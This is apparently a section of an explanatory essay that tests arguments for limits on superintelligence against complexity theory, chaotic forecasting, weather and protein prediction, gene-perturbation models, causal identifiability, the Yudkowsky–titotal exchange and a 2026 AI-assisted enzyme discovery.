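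*Notes on Optimizing in Non-Differentiable Worlds (I)* doubts that neural networks alone can lead to superintelligence, because they rely on functions in which small changes to the input make small changes to the output, and the world may not work that way. The lamp example shows that this difficulty is real. But a language model can write and run a short program that counts the live switches, and the program doesn't have to be smooth.

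Smoothness therefore depends partly on the reasoner. A problem that seems to require a blind search to one person may be routine for someone with a better description of it. Premise 3 leaves this out. But a better description may not exist. If a fair coin decided whether the lamp was on at each of the 1,048,576 settings, nobody could do much better than testing them all.

### Conjectured and proved hardness

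Many of the best-known claims that a computational problem is hard are conjectures based on what people have failed to do so far, so they may not be fixed limits on intelligence. The investment firm Pebblebed suggests that hard problems could form boxes that not even a superintelligence could escape, because intractability results hold however smart it is. This argument is reasonable for results that have been proven.

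The Exponential Time Hypothesis was one of these. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed it in 1999, and hundreds of studies relied on it before AI refuted it in 2026. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that Ryan Williams of MIT, a well-known sceptic of the hypothesis, said he felt vindicated.

The conditions of a 3-SAT problem can be read directly, so the problem was never a black box. Long before 2026, researchers had used these conditions to cut the worst-case search for n statements from about 2ⁿ steps to about 1.31ⁿ, or from about 10⁹⁰ to 10³⁵ for 300 statements. The refutation came from a further change of representation. Majdoddin (2026) explains in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* that Anthropic's method turns the counting of solutions into a calculation on a network of linked tables, then rewrites the links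 as a sum of positive and negative terms, each of which takes less computation.

*Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) shows that the new algorithms for 3-SAT also speed up every other problem in which a computer could guess an answer and check it. If guessing and checking takes *t* steps, an ordinary computer can replace the guess with a search whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than *t*.

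None of this makes hard problems easy in practice. Majdoddin calculates that, for problems with as many conditions as statements, even his improved version of Anthropic's method would beat the best older methods only when there are at least about 2⁴²⁰ conditions. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, about 2²⁶⁶.

Many results that assumed the refuted hypothesis also survive, with slightly weaker bounds, under a weaker conjecture from 1990 called the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) return to in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. It implies that no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT problem in about 2 to the power *n*⁰·⁹⁹ steps, or with any other fixed exponent below 1 in place of 0.99. With a million statements, *n*⁰·⁹⁹ is about 870,000, and 2 to that power is still far too many steps to run. The Satisfiability Hypothesis is also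 unproven, and Brunner and colleagues discuss what could replace it if it fails.

Some problems have been proved hard. If we change every minus sign in the formula for the determinant to a plus, we get the *permanent*, which for the small table is *ad* + *bc*. The trick of subtracting rows no longer works. NDTV reports that an internal Claude model has proved that no method built only from additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent in a number of steps that stays below a fixed power of the table's size, so more intelligence won't make one possible. But the theorem concerns exact answers. For tables without negative numbers, Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda had already found a polynomial-time method that uses random choices and approximates the permanent as closely as anyone wants.

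## How far complex systems can be predicted by calculation

Premise 4 in Sosin's argument is that complex systems have neither smooth solution spaces nor checkable answers. Many of the protein landscapes are easy to climb, which counts against the first part, and anyone can check tomorrow's weather forecast by waiting a day, which counts against the second. A more plausible version of the premise is that nobody can predict a complex system's behavior by calculating from its parts. Such calculations can fail for several reasons, which call for different remedies.

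| Obstacle | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Small errors at the start grow quickly | The weather in a month's time | More precise measurements, though each improvement adds only a little |
| Simulating the system takes too much computing | The path of every atom in a cell | Faster computers, or a shortcut that skips most of the work |
| Nobody knows how the parts affect each other | What a cell does when two of its genes change at once | Experiments on the parts and their combinations |

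### Errors that grow exponentially

Every real measurement contains some error, and in a *chaotic* system even a tiny error eventually ruins the forecast. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) makes this point in reply to Pierre-Simon Laplace. He wrote in 1814 that nothing, past or future, would be uncertain to an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of everything at one instant, if it could also analyse all this.

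Two nearly identical states of a chaotic system move apart exponentially. If the error at the start is δ₀, the error after time *t* is roughly

δ(*t*) = δ₀e^(λ*t*),

where λ measures how fast the system amplifies errors. The formula holds while the error is still small. If a forecast is useful until its error reaches Δ, it lasts for

*t* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

Halving δ₀ adds ln 2 to the logarithm, so the forecast lasts longer by ln 2/λ, the time an error takes to double. If errors double every day and a forecast can tolerate 1,000 times its initial error, it lasts about ten days. Extending it to 20 days would require measurements 1,000 times as precise, and extending it to 30 days would require them to be a million times as precise.

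Chaos limits prediction much less when errors double slowly. In 1989 Jacques Laskar found that errors in the calculated positions of the planets double about every three million years. Astronomers can therefore predict eclipses centuries ahead, even though the solar system is chaotic.

A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, is at the other extreme. The blog post *Non-Physical Intelligence Has A Ceiling*, by chaotropy, tests forecasts against high-speed film that IBM researchers shot of a real one. Equations fitted to the film typically followed the pendulum for 0.91 seconds before they were wrong by a tenth of its length. A small neural network's forecasts lasted 0.50 seconds. The blogger then ran the equations from two starting positions closer together than the camera could resolve, and the two runs stayed together for 1.40 seconds. A perfect theory of the pendulum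 would therefore extend the forecast by about half a second, while a camera ten times as precise would extend it by about one second.

The 1.40-second limit applies to a forecaster who uses only the pendulum's measured state at a single instant. A cleverer one could also use the preceding frames to rule out starting positions that don't fit the earlier motion. Similarly, according to chaotropy, the European forecasting centre keeps correcting its latest weather forecast with new observations, using about 60 million of the roughly 800 million it receives each day. Weather forecasts have gained roughly a day of useful range per decade.

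### The limit for weather

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a simulation of simplified weather from a printout that gave one value as 0.506 instead of 0.506127. The new run soon looked nothing like the old one. In 1969 he argued that weather forecasts may have a limit that no measurement could overcome. Errors in small features, such as gusts and single clouds, grow faster than errors in large storms. As measurements reach finer details, each improvement therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first improvement added five days, the next 2.5, the next 1.25 and so on, all of them together would never add more than ten days.

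*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the usual two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 study led by Jule Charney, in which errors doubled every five days. More recent estimates are somewhat longer. One study found that reducing today's starting errors tenfold would allow useful forecasts for about 15 days outside the tropics. Others started one model from almost identical states and found limits of 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them. Averaging many forecasts cancels some of the errors and gives a limit of about 23 days.

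AI models have changed how people make these forecasts. Google DeepMind's GraphCast learned from a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2015, which combines old observations with a physics-based model. GraphCast takes two snapshots of the atmosphere six hours apart, predicts the next one, and repeats the process using its own predictions. Its developers did not program it with the equations of moving air. chaotropy reports that such models now match or beat forecasts based on those equations, but still need fresh measurements to start from.

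Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast to test whether any starting state would have led to a good forecast a month ahead. They ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, and calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error. Then they adjusted those numbers slightly and ran it again, gradually extending the forecast. For 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the error at ten days by an average of 86%. They also tuned 61 forecasts over 32 days, and these stayed useful for 27.5 days.

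Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the tuning uses the weather that came later. The tuning may also make up for faults in GraphCast instead of correcting the measured state of the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim checked this by giving the tuned starting states to Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design. Its error four days ahead fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

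In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), Vonich and Hakim left the starting states alone and adjusted GraphCast itself. This reduced its error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got from adjusting the starting states. They then adjusted both, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. Without the adjustments to GraphCast, the accepted changes cut its error by 31%, compared with 79% for unrestricted changes. Much of the original gain therefore seems to be specific to GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that the 30-day result reveals a longer limit, because the tuning may have fitted chance features of the weather they studied.

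The version of GraphCast that Vonich and Hakim used also divides the world into cells about 110 kilometres wide at the equator, so it can't represent the gusts and clouds that worried Lorenz. Tiny errors in the model double in about a day, without the faster growth that occurs at small scales. Vonich and Hakim suggest that this faster growth may hardly affect large weather systems, but their model may leave out whatever sets the two-week limit. That limit looks less certain than it once did, but nobody has found a way to identify the right starting state before the weather happens.

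### Predicting averages and avoiding chaos

Many useful predictions don't require calculating a system's exact path. For example, one sequence starts with a number *x* between 0 and 1, and each step replaces *x* with 4*x*(1 − *x*). An error doubles at each step on average, so a computer that stores 15 digits can no longer calculate the sequence accurately after about 50 steps. But mathematicians know how often the values fall in each range. For almost every starting number, a third of the values are below ¼, a third are between ¼ and ¾, and a third are above ¾.

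Some overall properties of a complex system can be predicted even when its details can't. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Rome at noon on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. The molecules of a gas collide chaotically, yet an engineer can calculate the gas's pressure from its temperature, volume and amount. An insurer needs to know how many houses will flood in a typical decade, but it doesn't need to know which ones will flood next spring.

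Heninger and Johnson point out that the average behaviour of a chaotic system can't always be predicted. Some chaotic systems can settle into any of several kinds of behaviour depending on how they start. In others, the averages change unpredictably. A few patterns may remain even then, and a superintelligence might find some that people have missed, but it could not recover the details that chaos has made unpredictable. Averages are also little help in predicting a single event, such as one election. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons can behave chaotically, though nobody knows how much this limits predictions of what people will do.

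Engineers can also choose to build systems that are easier to predict. A clockmaker who wants regular ticks uses a single pendulum, not a double one. Frequent measurement can also keep an unpredictable system under control. In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small, well-timed nudges can hold a chaotic system on a regular path. A dragonfly likewise doesn't need a long forecast to catch its prey. chaotropy describes hunts that last less than half a second, in which the dragonfly corrects its course within 70 milliseconds of a turn by the prey. About 95% of these hunts succeed.

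But it can be hard to tell in advance which designs will behave well. The engine that lifted the Saturn V moon rocket went through about 3,200 full-scale tests. In about 2,000 of them, engineers were trying to keep the flame and the sound waves in the chamber from reinforcing each other strongly enough to destroy the engine. The plate that sprayed in the fuel went through many layouts, and engineers judged each new one by test-firing it.

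### When simulation takes too long

Even with a perfectly measured starting state and complete knowledge of the rules, a calculation may take too long to be useful. A human cell contains roughly 10¹⁴ atoms, and a simulation of moving atoms advances by about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) at a time. Simulating one day of the cell's life would take almost 10²⁰ steps. A computer that does 10¹⁸ operations a second would need more than 250 million years, even if each atom took only one operation per step.

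Whether a faster way exists depends on the system. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if no method can find its later states much faster than running it step by step. He argued in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that many natural systems are computationally irreducible, including some with very simple rules. His favourite example is rule 30, the cellular automaton whose output Finzi and colleagues' networks could not tell from noise.

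A process can look complicated and still have a shortcut. In another automaton, rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. Its patterns can look as disorderly as those of rule 30. But after 1,024 steps, a cell is 1 if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places away from it was 1 at the start, so we can skip the steps in between. Failing to find a shortcut is only weak evidence that none exists.

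Irreducibility also depends on the question being asked about a system. Predicting whether a cell will divide tomorrow doesn't require the position of every atom, so the 250 million years is the time needed to answer a question that biologists rarely ask.

### Whether a universe can simulate itself

Sosin gives the most general form of the argument about computing resources, which is that the smallest perfect simulator of the universe is the universe itself. A counting argument supports him if the universe is finite. A computer that is only part of the universe has fewer possible states than the whole, so it can't have a different memory state for every possible state of the universe.

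The other common argument is that a simulation of the universe run from inside it would never end, because it would have to include the computer running it, which would be running a simulation that includes the computer, and so on. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) treats this recursion as an obstacle to simulating a universe from within, but not from outside.

David Wolpert, who also proved one of the no free lunch theorems, has shown that the recursion is not a logical barrier. Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, divides a universe into a computer and everything else. Let *w* be the starting state of everything else and *n* the program in the computer. If the universe follows a computable rule *g*, its full state at time *t* is *g*(*t*, *w*, *n*). The computer needs a program *n*\* that takes in *w* and outputs

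*g*(*t*, *w*, *n*\*).

This looks circular, because the program has to predict a universe that contains the program itself. But a theorem that Stephen Kleene published in 1938 guarantees that such a program exists. One of Wolpert's examples works like this:

1. The computer records the starting state of everything else.
2. Until time *t*, it does nothing except count.
3. It then calculates what everything else was like at time *t*. It adds its own state at that time, which it knows because it was only counting.

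Wolpert admits that this might seem like cheating and gives another version in which the computer calculates throughout. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *New mathematical framework reshapes debate over simulation hypothesis* (2025), his work also shows that a simulated universe doesn't have to be computationally weaker than the one simulating it.

The result depends on strong assumptions, including that the computer can extend its memory without limit, which is how it avoids the counting argument. Wolpert doesn't claim that our universe allows this. He also proves that the computer always finishes its answer after the moment the answer describes. If at time *t* its memory already held a complete description of the universe at that time, the description would have to include everything in the memory and everything outside it, so it would be longer than itself.

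Sosin's line may therefore be true of our universe, but it is not a law of logic. Either way, we can infer little from it about what intelligence can achieve, because hardly anyone needs a perfect simulation. An astronomer can predict an eclipse centuries ahead because the calculation ignores nearly every atom in the Earth and the moon and doesn't have to include the computer running it. A forum post, *To MIRI-style folk, you can’t simulate the universe from the beginning*, argues that chaos and a lack of room rule out an exact simulation, however clever the simulator is. One reply is that a reasoner can work with probabilities. We can't know what a neighbour was thinking at noon yesterday, but we can guess that it was more likely to be about their own family than about ours.

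### Protein structures

Protein folding is a case where a calculation that requires a great deal of computing turned out to have a shortcut. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Around 1960 Christian Anfinsen and his colleagues unfolded an enzyme and found that it could refold correctly on its own. For many proteins, the sequence of amino acids is therefore enough to determine the shape. Chaos is also not much of an obstacle to prediction, because an unfolded chain can start in a huge number of positions and still end up in the same shape.

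Physicists knew the forces between atoms, but simulating how most proteins fold took far too much computing. Researchers had measured structures one at a time, mostly by firing X-rays at protein crystals, and had collected them in the Protein Data Bank since 1971. The archive held about 170,000 structures when Google DeepMind used it to train AlphaFold 2. The system also used databases of protein sequences from many species, because positions that tend to change together across a family of related proteins are often close together in the folded shape.

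In blind tests, entrants predict protein structures that researchers have measured but not yet published. According to chaotropy, the best methods used to score around 40%, the first AlphaFold approached 60% and AlphaFold 2 passed 90%. AlphaFold 2 has since predicted structures for about 200 million proteins, more than 1,000 times the number in the archive it learned from.

Proteins are complex systems in the sense used here, and their structures can be predicted and checked, so premise 4 is false for proteins. But AlphaFold 2 supports Sosin's view that such progress depends on data. It learned from half a century of experiments how to predict structures without running the simulation, and nobody has shown that a cleverer reasoner could have found such a method without those experiments.

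### How cells respond to changed genes

Predicting how a cell will respond to changes in its genes has been much harder. Making one gene more or less active can affect thousands of others. Several groups have trained deep-learning models to predict these effects, partly to help researchers choose which experiments to do.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven such models. Five were *foundation models*, which had already been trained on large collections of cell data. The test used data from an experiment in which biologists made genes in leukaemia cells more active, 100 of them one at a time and 124 pairs together. The models trained on the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other pairs.

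The researchers compared them with a simple sum. If *y*₀ is the activity of some other gene in untreated cells, and *y*_A and *y*_B are its activity when someone has changed gene A or gene B, the prediction for changing both is

*y*_A + *y*_B − *y*₀,

with all activity on a logarithmic scale. If the values are 5 in untreated cells, 6 with A and 7 with B, the prediction for the pair is 8. All seven models made substantially larger errors than this sum.

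Adding the separate effects of two genes can't predict interactions, where the effect of the pair differs from that sum. None of the deep-learning models tested found interactions better than a rule that always predicts no change. They also didn't consistently beat the average response in the training data at predicting the effects of single genes that were absent from training.

The best method for unseen genes was a simple linear model first trained on data from similar experiments on a different kind of cell. Training on large collections of ordinary cells helped only a little, perhaps because observing undisturbed cells doesn't show how they respond to changes. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues note that they used only four data sets, all from cancer cells.

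Later studies confirm the difficulty but report more favorable results for deep learning. *VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models and found that the complex ones did not consistently beat simple ones at predicting broad trends. Even when both genes in a pair had appeared in training, every model identified on average fewer than 10 of the 50 most affected genes. *Systema* also found that, across ten data sets, simple averages performed about as well as three established methods.

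*A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on 25 data sets. It found that PerturbNet, a deep-learning method, was the best at identifying which genes changed, for both unseen genes and combinations. But no method worked consistently on new types of cell.

These rankings depend heavily on how researchers score the predictions. In Li and colleagues' tests, the correlation between predicted and actual gene activity was above 0.95 on most data sets, and it tended to be highest when the change had little effect. In those cases, a model can score well by predicting that the cells stay the same. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* notes that some newer comparisons use measures on which foundation models do better, and concludes that "the jury is still out".

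The main obstacle here is probably missing knowledge of how genes affect each other. These models predict average responses across many cells, so they don't have to track any single cell. Computing power doesn't seem to be the main problem either, since models that used a lot of computation often did no better than simple sums, while data from more gene-change experiments helped.

Cell responses therefore fit Sosin's argument better than protein structures do, but predictions about them can still be checked, since a laboratory can change the genes and measure what happens. The difficulty is the number of experiments needed. Humans have about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, which make about 200 million pairs, and the leukaemia experiment covered 124 of those pairs. Li and colleagues also found that predictions get worse the more a new cell type differs from those in the training data,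 so measuring every pair in leukaemia cells would not be enough to predict how other cells respond.

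## What existing data cannot settle

More experiments helped the models of cell responses, but that may have been only because today's models learn inefficiently. Premise 5 is the stronger claim that progress on complex systems depends on new data and experiments, however intelligent the reasoner is. It is true only if existing data leave some questions open even for a reasoner with unlimited time and memory. This can happen when two hypotheses predict exactly the same data, or data so similar that nobody has collected enough to tell them apart.

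### Theories that fit the same observations

Philosophers of science call the choice between two theories *underdetermined* if both fit all the evidence so far. In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus proposed that the Earth and the other planets circle the sun. In 1588 Tycho Brahe proposed that the sun circles the Earth while the other planets circle the sun. The two systems can put every planet in the same direction from the Earth at every moment, so even a perfect record of where the planets appear in the sky could not show which was right.

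In 1610 Galileo saw that Venus has a full set of phases, like the moon. This ruled out Ptolemy's system but fitted both Copernicus's and Tycho's. To decide between those two, astronomers had to measure something else, such as the tiny yearly shift in a star's position caused by the Earth's motion round the sun, which Friedrich Bessel reported in 1838.

Most astronomers had sided with Copernicus long before then, because Newton's laws explain why a light planet circles a heavy sun. Good reasoning can therefore lead people to the right theory before the decisive data arrive, but it can also lead them to a wrong one, as when Le Verrier explained Mercury's orbit with a second unseen planet.

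Some competing explanations will always fit the data equally well, however much data of the same kind people collect. A quantity is *identifiable* from a kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would determine its value. If two people always step on a scale together and it reads 150 kg, weighing them a million times gives a more exact total, but 70 kg and 80 kg will always fit as well as 60 kg and 90 kg. Only the total is identifiable from these weighings. Weighing one person alone, just once, would be enough to work out both weights.

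### Correlation and cause

Causes often cannot be identified from existing data. Suppose gene A and gene B are each active in half of cells, and the two are in the same state in 90% of cells. Then both are active in 45% of cells, neither is active in another 45%, and exactly one is active in the remaining 10%.

Two genes, A and B, might each be active half the time. If A controls B, and B copies A's state 90% of the time, both are active with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The probability is the same if B controls A instead, or if a hidden third gene controls both and each copies its state about 94.7% of the time. Observing A and B can't distinguish these explanations, which differ only in what happens when a biologist switches one of the genes on.

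| Explanation | Cells where A and B agree | Cells with B active after someone switches A on | Cells with A active after someone switches B on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A controls B | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| B controls A | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| A hidden gene controls both | 90% | 50% | 50% |

If B controls A, switching A on overrides B's influence but does nothing to B, which stays active in half the cells.

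Bayes' theorem shows why watching more cells doesn't help. Evidence multiplies the odds between two explanations by the ratio of its probabilities under each. Here that ratio is 1 for every possible set of records, so a reasoner who starts with even odds still has even odds after ten billion cells. By the data processing inequality, a cleverer analysis of the same records can't help either.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels. The first is about what we see, such as how often B is active when A is. The second is about what would happen if we acted, such as by switching A on. The third is about what would have happened otherwise, such as whether B would have been active in this particular cell if A had not been.

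Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved the *causal hierarchy theorem* in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2022). It states that for almost every causal model, answering every question at one level still leaves some questions at a higher level unanswered. "Almost every" means that a model picked at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being an exception.

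The theorem also limits what experiments can show. Suppose that in a trial, half the patients given a drug recover, and so do half of those not given it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would have stayed ill without it and prevent everyone else from recovering. A larger trial wouldn't show which is true, because both explanations predict 50% recovery in each group and nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

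### When records can replace an experiment

The theorem applies to reasoners who have data but no other knowledge of how the causes are arranged. People usually know something more. For example, if A always becomes active an hour before B, B can't be controlling A, though a hidden gene could still control both.

Data on other variables can also help. Suppose a third gene, C, is correlated with A but not with B. If A controlled B, anything correlated with A should normally also be correlated with B, so A probably doesn't control B. This inference assumes that no two influences cancel exactly.

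Inheritance can also serve as a natural experiment. People with more HDL, often called "good" cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks. HDL might protect the heart, or a healthy way of life might both raise HDL and protect the heart. Parents pass on gene variants at random, so people who inherit a variant that raises HDL are like the treated group in a trial. In 2012 Benjamin Voight and colleagues compared about 21,000 heart attack patients with about 95,000 other people. Carriers of one such variant had higher HDL but no lower risk of a heart attack. Most drugs that raise HDL have since disappointed in trials too.

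This method assumes that the variant affects the heart only through HDL, which the same data can't fully confirm. It also relies on knowing how inheritance works, which people learned from breeding experiments. A more intelligent reasoner might notice many natural experiments that others have missed, and could use them to answer causal questions without a laboratory. But it could not use a natural experiment that never happened. For example, if a new drug does something that no human gene variant does, inherited differences won't show its effect.

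### When a new policy changes behaviour

Economists face another version of the problem, because people may change their behaviour in response to the policy being evaluated. Robert Lucas made this argument, known as the *Lucas critique*, in 1976.

His main example was the relation between inflation and unemployment. In several decades of records, unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher, which suggested that governments could buy jobs with inflation. A simple model shows how this can fail. Let *u* be unemployment, π inflation and πᵉ the inflation people expect, all in per cent:

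*u* = 5 − 0.5(π − πᵉ).

Suppose people have always expected 2% inflation, and unemployment is 5% when inflation matches that expectation. In a year when prices unexpectedly rise by 4%, unemployment is 4%. An economist who studies these years will correctly find that each extra point of inflation went with half a point less unemployment. But if the government then aims for 4% inflation every year, people come to expect it, and unemployment returns to 5%. The old records could not have shown this directly, because they contain no year in which people expected 4%.

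In the late 1960s, Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps reasoned from how workers and employers set wages that the trade-off between inflation and unemployment would disappear once people expected inflation. In 1975 the United States had inflation of about 9% and unemployment of about 8.5%, though a jump in oil prices was partly responsible. So reasoning can sometimes anticipate behaviour that is absent from the data, which counts against a strict reading of premise 5. Reasoning was much less useful for working out how quickly expectations would adjust.

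Lucas wanted economists to build models from features that policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences. Economists still disagree about which features are that stable.

### Too few observations

Even when data can distinguish two hypotheses in principle, there may be too little of it. Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads is either 0.50 or 0.51. The share of heads in *n* tosses typically differs from the true chance by about 0.5/√*n*, the standard error. The usual standards allow a 5% chance of calling a fair coin biased and require an 80% chance, called the *power*, of detecting the biased one.

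1. To meet the 5% standard, we call the coin biased only if the share of heads is at least 1.96 standard errors away from 0.50.
2. To have 80% power, that cut-off must be 0.84 standard errors below 0.51.
3. The gap of 0.01 must therefore equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, so 0.01 = 2.80 × 0.5/√*n*.
4. This gives √*n* = 140, so *n* = 19,600.

A reasoner who is sure that the coin doesn't favour tails can test only for extra heads, which takes about 15,500 tosses. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no test with a fixed number of tosses can achieve the same error rates with fewer, so greater intelligence would not reduce that number.

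Halving the difference between the hypotheses quadruples the number of observations needed to tell them apart, so small effects require large samples. If a drug cuts the risk of death from 10% to 9%, a trial that meets the same standards needs about 13,500 patients in each group. If existing records cover only 500 comparable patients, no analysis of their deaths alone will reliably detect the benefit.

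But the limit holds only if the tosses are the only evidence. Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery studied the mechanics of a spinning coin and measured some filmed tosses. They concluded in 2007 that a coin lands the same way up as it started about 51% of the time. František Bartoš and colleagues later recorded 350,757 tosses and found a figure of 50.8%. Diaconis and his colleagues came close to this figure using a theory and a few measurements of another kind, without hundreds of thousands of tosses.

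### Three frames of a falling apple

A different intuition is that people already have plenty of data and waste most of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of superintelligent AI, gave this view its best-known form in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story, the average IQ on Earth is 140, and stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit a second. After about a month and a half, people have 4,194,304 bits, which seem to form a picture. Two more pictures follow at ten-year intervals. By the third, physicists have worked out much of the physics of the world that the pictures show.

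Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have invented general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though it might still consider Newton's theory more likely.

Three frames do contain more than one might expect. If an apple's position in successive frames is *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃, then

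*y*₃ − 2*y*₂ + *y*₁

is zero if its speed is constant and positive if it is speeding up in the direction we measure. The third frame is therefore the first that can show acceleration. Yudkowsky accepts that data have limits. On average, one more bit can't eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and a bit with no correlation to some quantity reveals nothing about it. But these limits are generous. If a theory takes 10,000 bits to write down, 10,000 ideally informative bits could single it out from every other theory of that length, and a webcam frame can contain millions of bits.

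Most bits of real data provide far less information than an ideal bit would. The blogger titotal, who has a doctorate in computational physics, replied in 2023 that a 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on is hardly more useful than one from a toy camera. Similarly, a coin toss produces one bit of data, but the first toss provides on average only about 0.00007 bits of information about whether the chance of heads is 0.50 or 0.51.

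titotal grants that the first few frames would tell a superintelligence a great deal. It could notice that the apple is a solid object in three dimensions and that it accelerates. After that, each frame adds less, and many explanations of the acceleration remain. The ground might push or pull on everything equally. Objects might have an unseen property like electric charge. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation, that masses attract each other, requires an object outside the picture with about 10²⁵ times the mass of the apple.

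Two falling apples attract each other, but so weakly that a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times as hard. They look like evidence against Newton because they seem to fall in parallel. In 1798, Henry Cavendish measured this attraction between heavy lead balls, using a delicate balance and an enclosure that kept out draughts.

A webcam also can't show how gravity weakens with distance. The apple is about 6.4 million metres from the Earth's centre, so falling one metre increases the gravity on it by only about three parts in ten million under Newton's inverse-square law, or about five parts in ten million under an inverse-cube law. The difference between Newton's theory and general relativity is smaller still, about one part in a billion at the Earth's surface.

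titotal then reveals that the pictures of an apple and some grass in the post are computer graphics. The software that made them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so a reasoner that confidently inferred either from those pictures would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

The two writers are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky wrote only that general relativity would be under consideration, whereas titotal mainly attacks the idea that a superintelligence would think it fairly likely. Yudkowsky's claim is true but nearly trivial for an ideal reasoner with Solomonoff's list of programs, because the list includes relativity before the reasoner sees any frames. The claim is more interesting for a bounded reasoner. One of titotal's rival explanations, the accelerating spaceship, is the idea Einstein started from. Noticing that the frames can't rule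 it out could therefore be a first step towards relativity, though it would give no reason to believe the finished theory.

titotal is therefore right that three frames can't establish the laws of gravity, and this identifies the part of premise 5 that holds for any reasoner. If existing evidence and sound background knowledge leave a quantity unidentified, or provide too few observations to estimate it, only new evidence can settle it. That evidence need not come from an experiment, as Bessel's star shows.

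But the exchange doesn't refute Yudkowsky's broader point that people use data badly. People had watched things fall for thousands of years before Galileo worked out that the distance fallen grows with the square of the time. titotal also thinks an AI given the results of past experiments could have found the laws of physics much faster than people did, and accepts that no real system would be limited to a few pictures.

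Even a reasoner that knew every law of physics would not know which of the countless possible organisms had evolved. People have to find that out by observation, though they have already collected far more DNA sequences than anyone has studied.

### The search for unusual enzymes

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery from such a collection in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted to edit genes. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude agents to find interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), the researchers provided five examples and the agents wrote their own search software.

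Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that about 950 agents worked for 21 hours, collecting more than 200,000 possible reverse transcriptases, narrowing them to about 3,500 candidate systems and choosing some 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed regularly spaced repeats beside one of the reverse transcriptase genes. Anthropic named this system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase. It occurs mainly in viruses that infect bacteria, and it also includes a gene for a protein whose function is unknown.

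The search supports Yudkowsky's view that existing data contain things people have missed. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that conventional software sorts genes by features chosen in advance and can overlook anything else odd about them. A human expert can notice these oddities but can't read billions of sequences. The agents also found data from a 2022 experiment that recorded the RNA in bacteria infected by one of these viruses. The original researchers had not studied ART, but their data showed that the repeats produce many small RNA molecules.

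ART was less new than the announcement suggested. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* reports that a 2021 paper had already described one of the enzymes and a stretch of noncoding DNA beside it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, acknowledged that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system.

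The closest overlap was with work by Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist, and his colleagues at the University of Copenhagen. Mestre had come across the same enzymes in 2022, and the team nicknamed the systems "jumbotrons" after the jumbo phages (unusually large viruses) that carry them. Mestre says the team found the repeats more than a year before the announcement and had analysed the same 2022 data. They had not published this work, but they had shared drafts and results with Claude while using it for writing and other tasks.

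Mestre doesn't allege that Anthropic deliberately took the work. He offers two explanations in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. The team's information may have reached the model through training, or people may have guided the search more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. He thinks the second is more plausible. Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team has no access to them.

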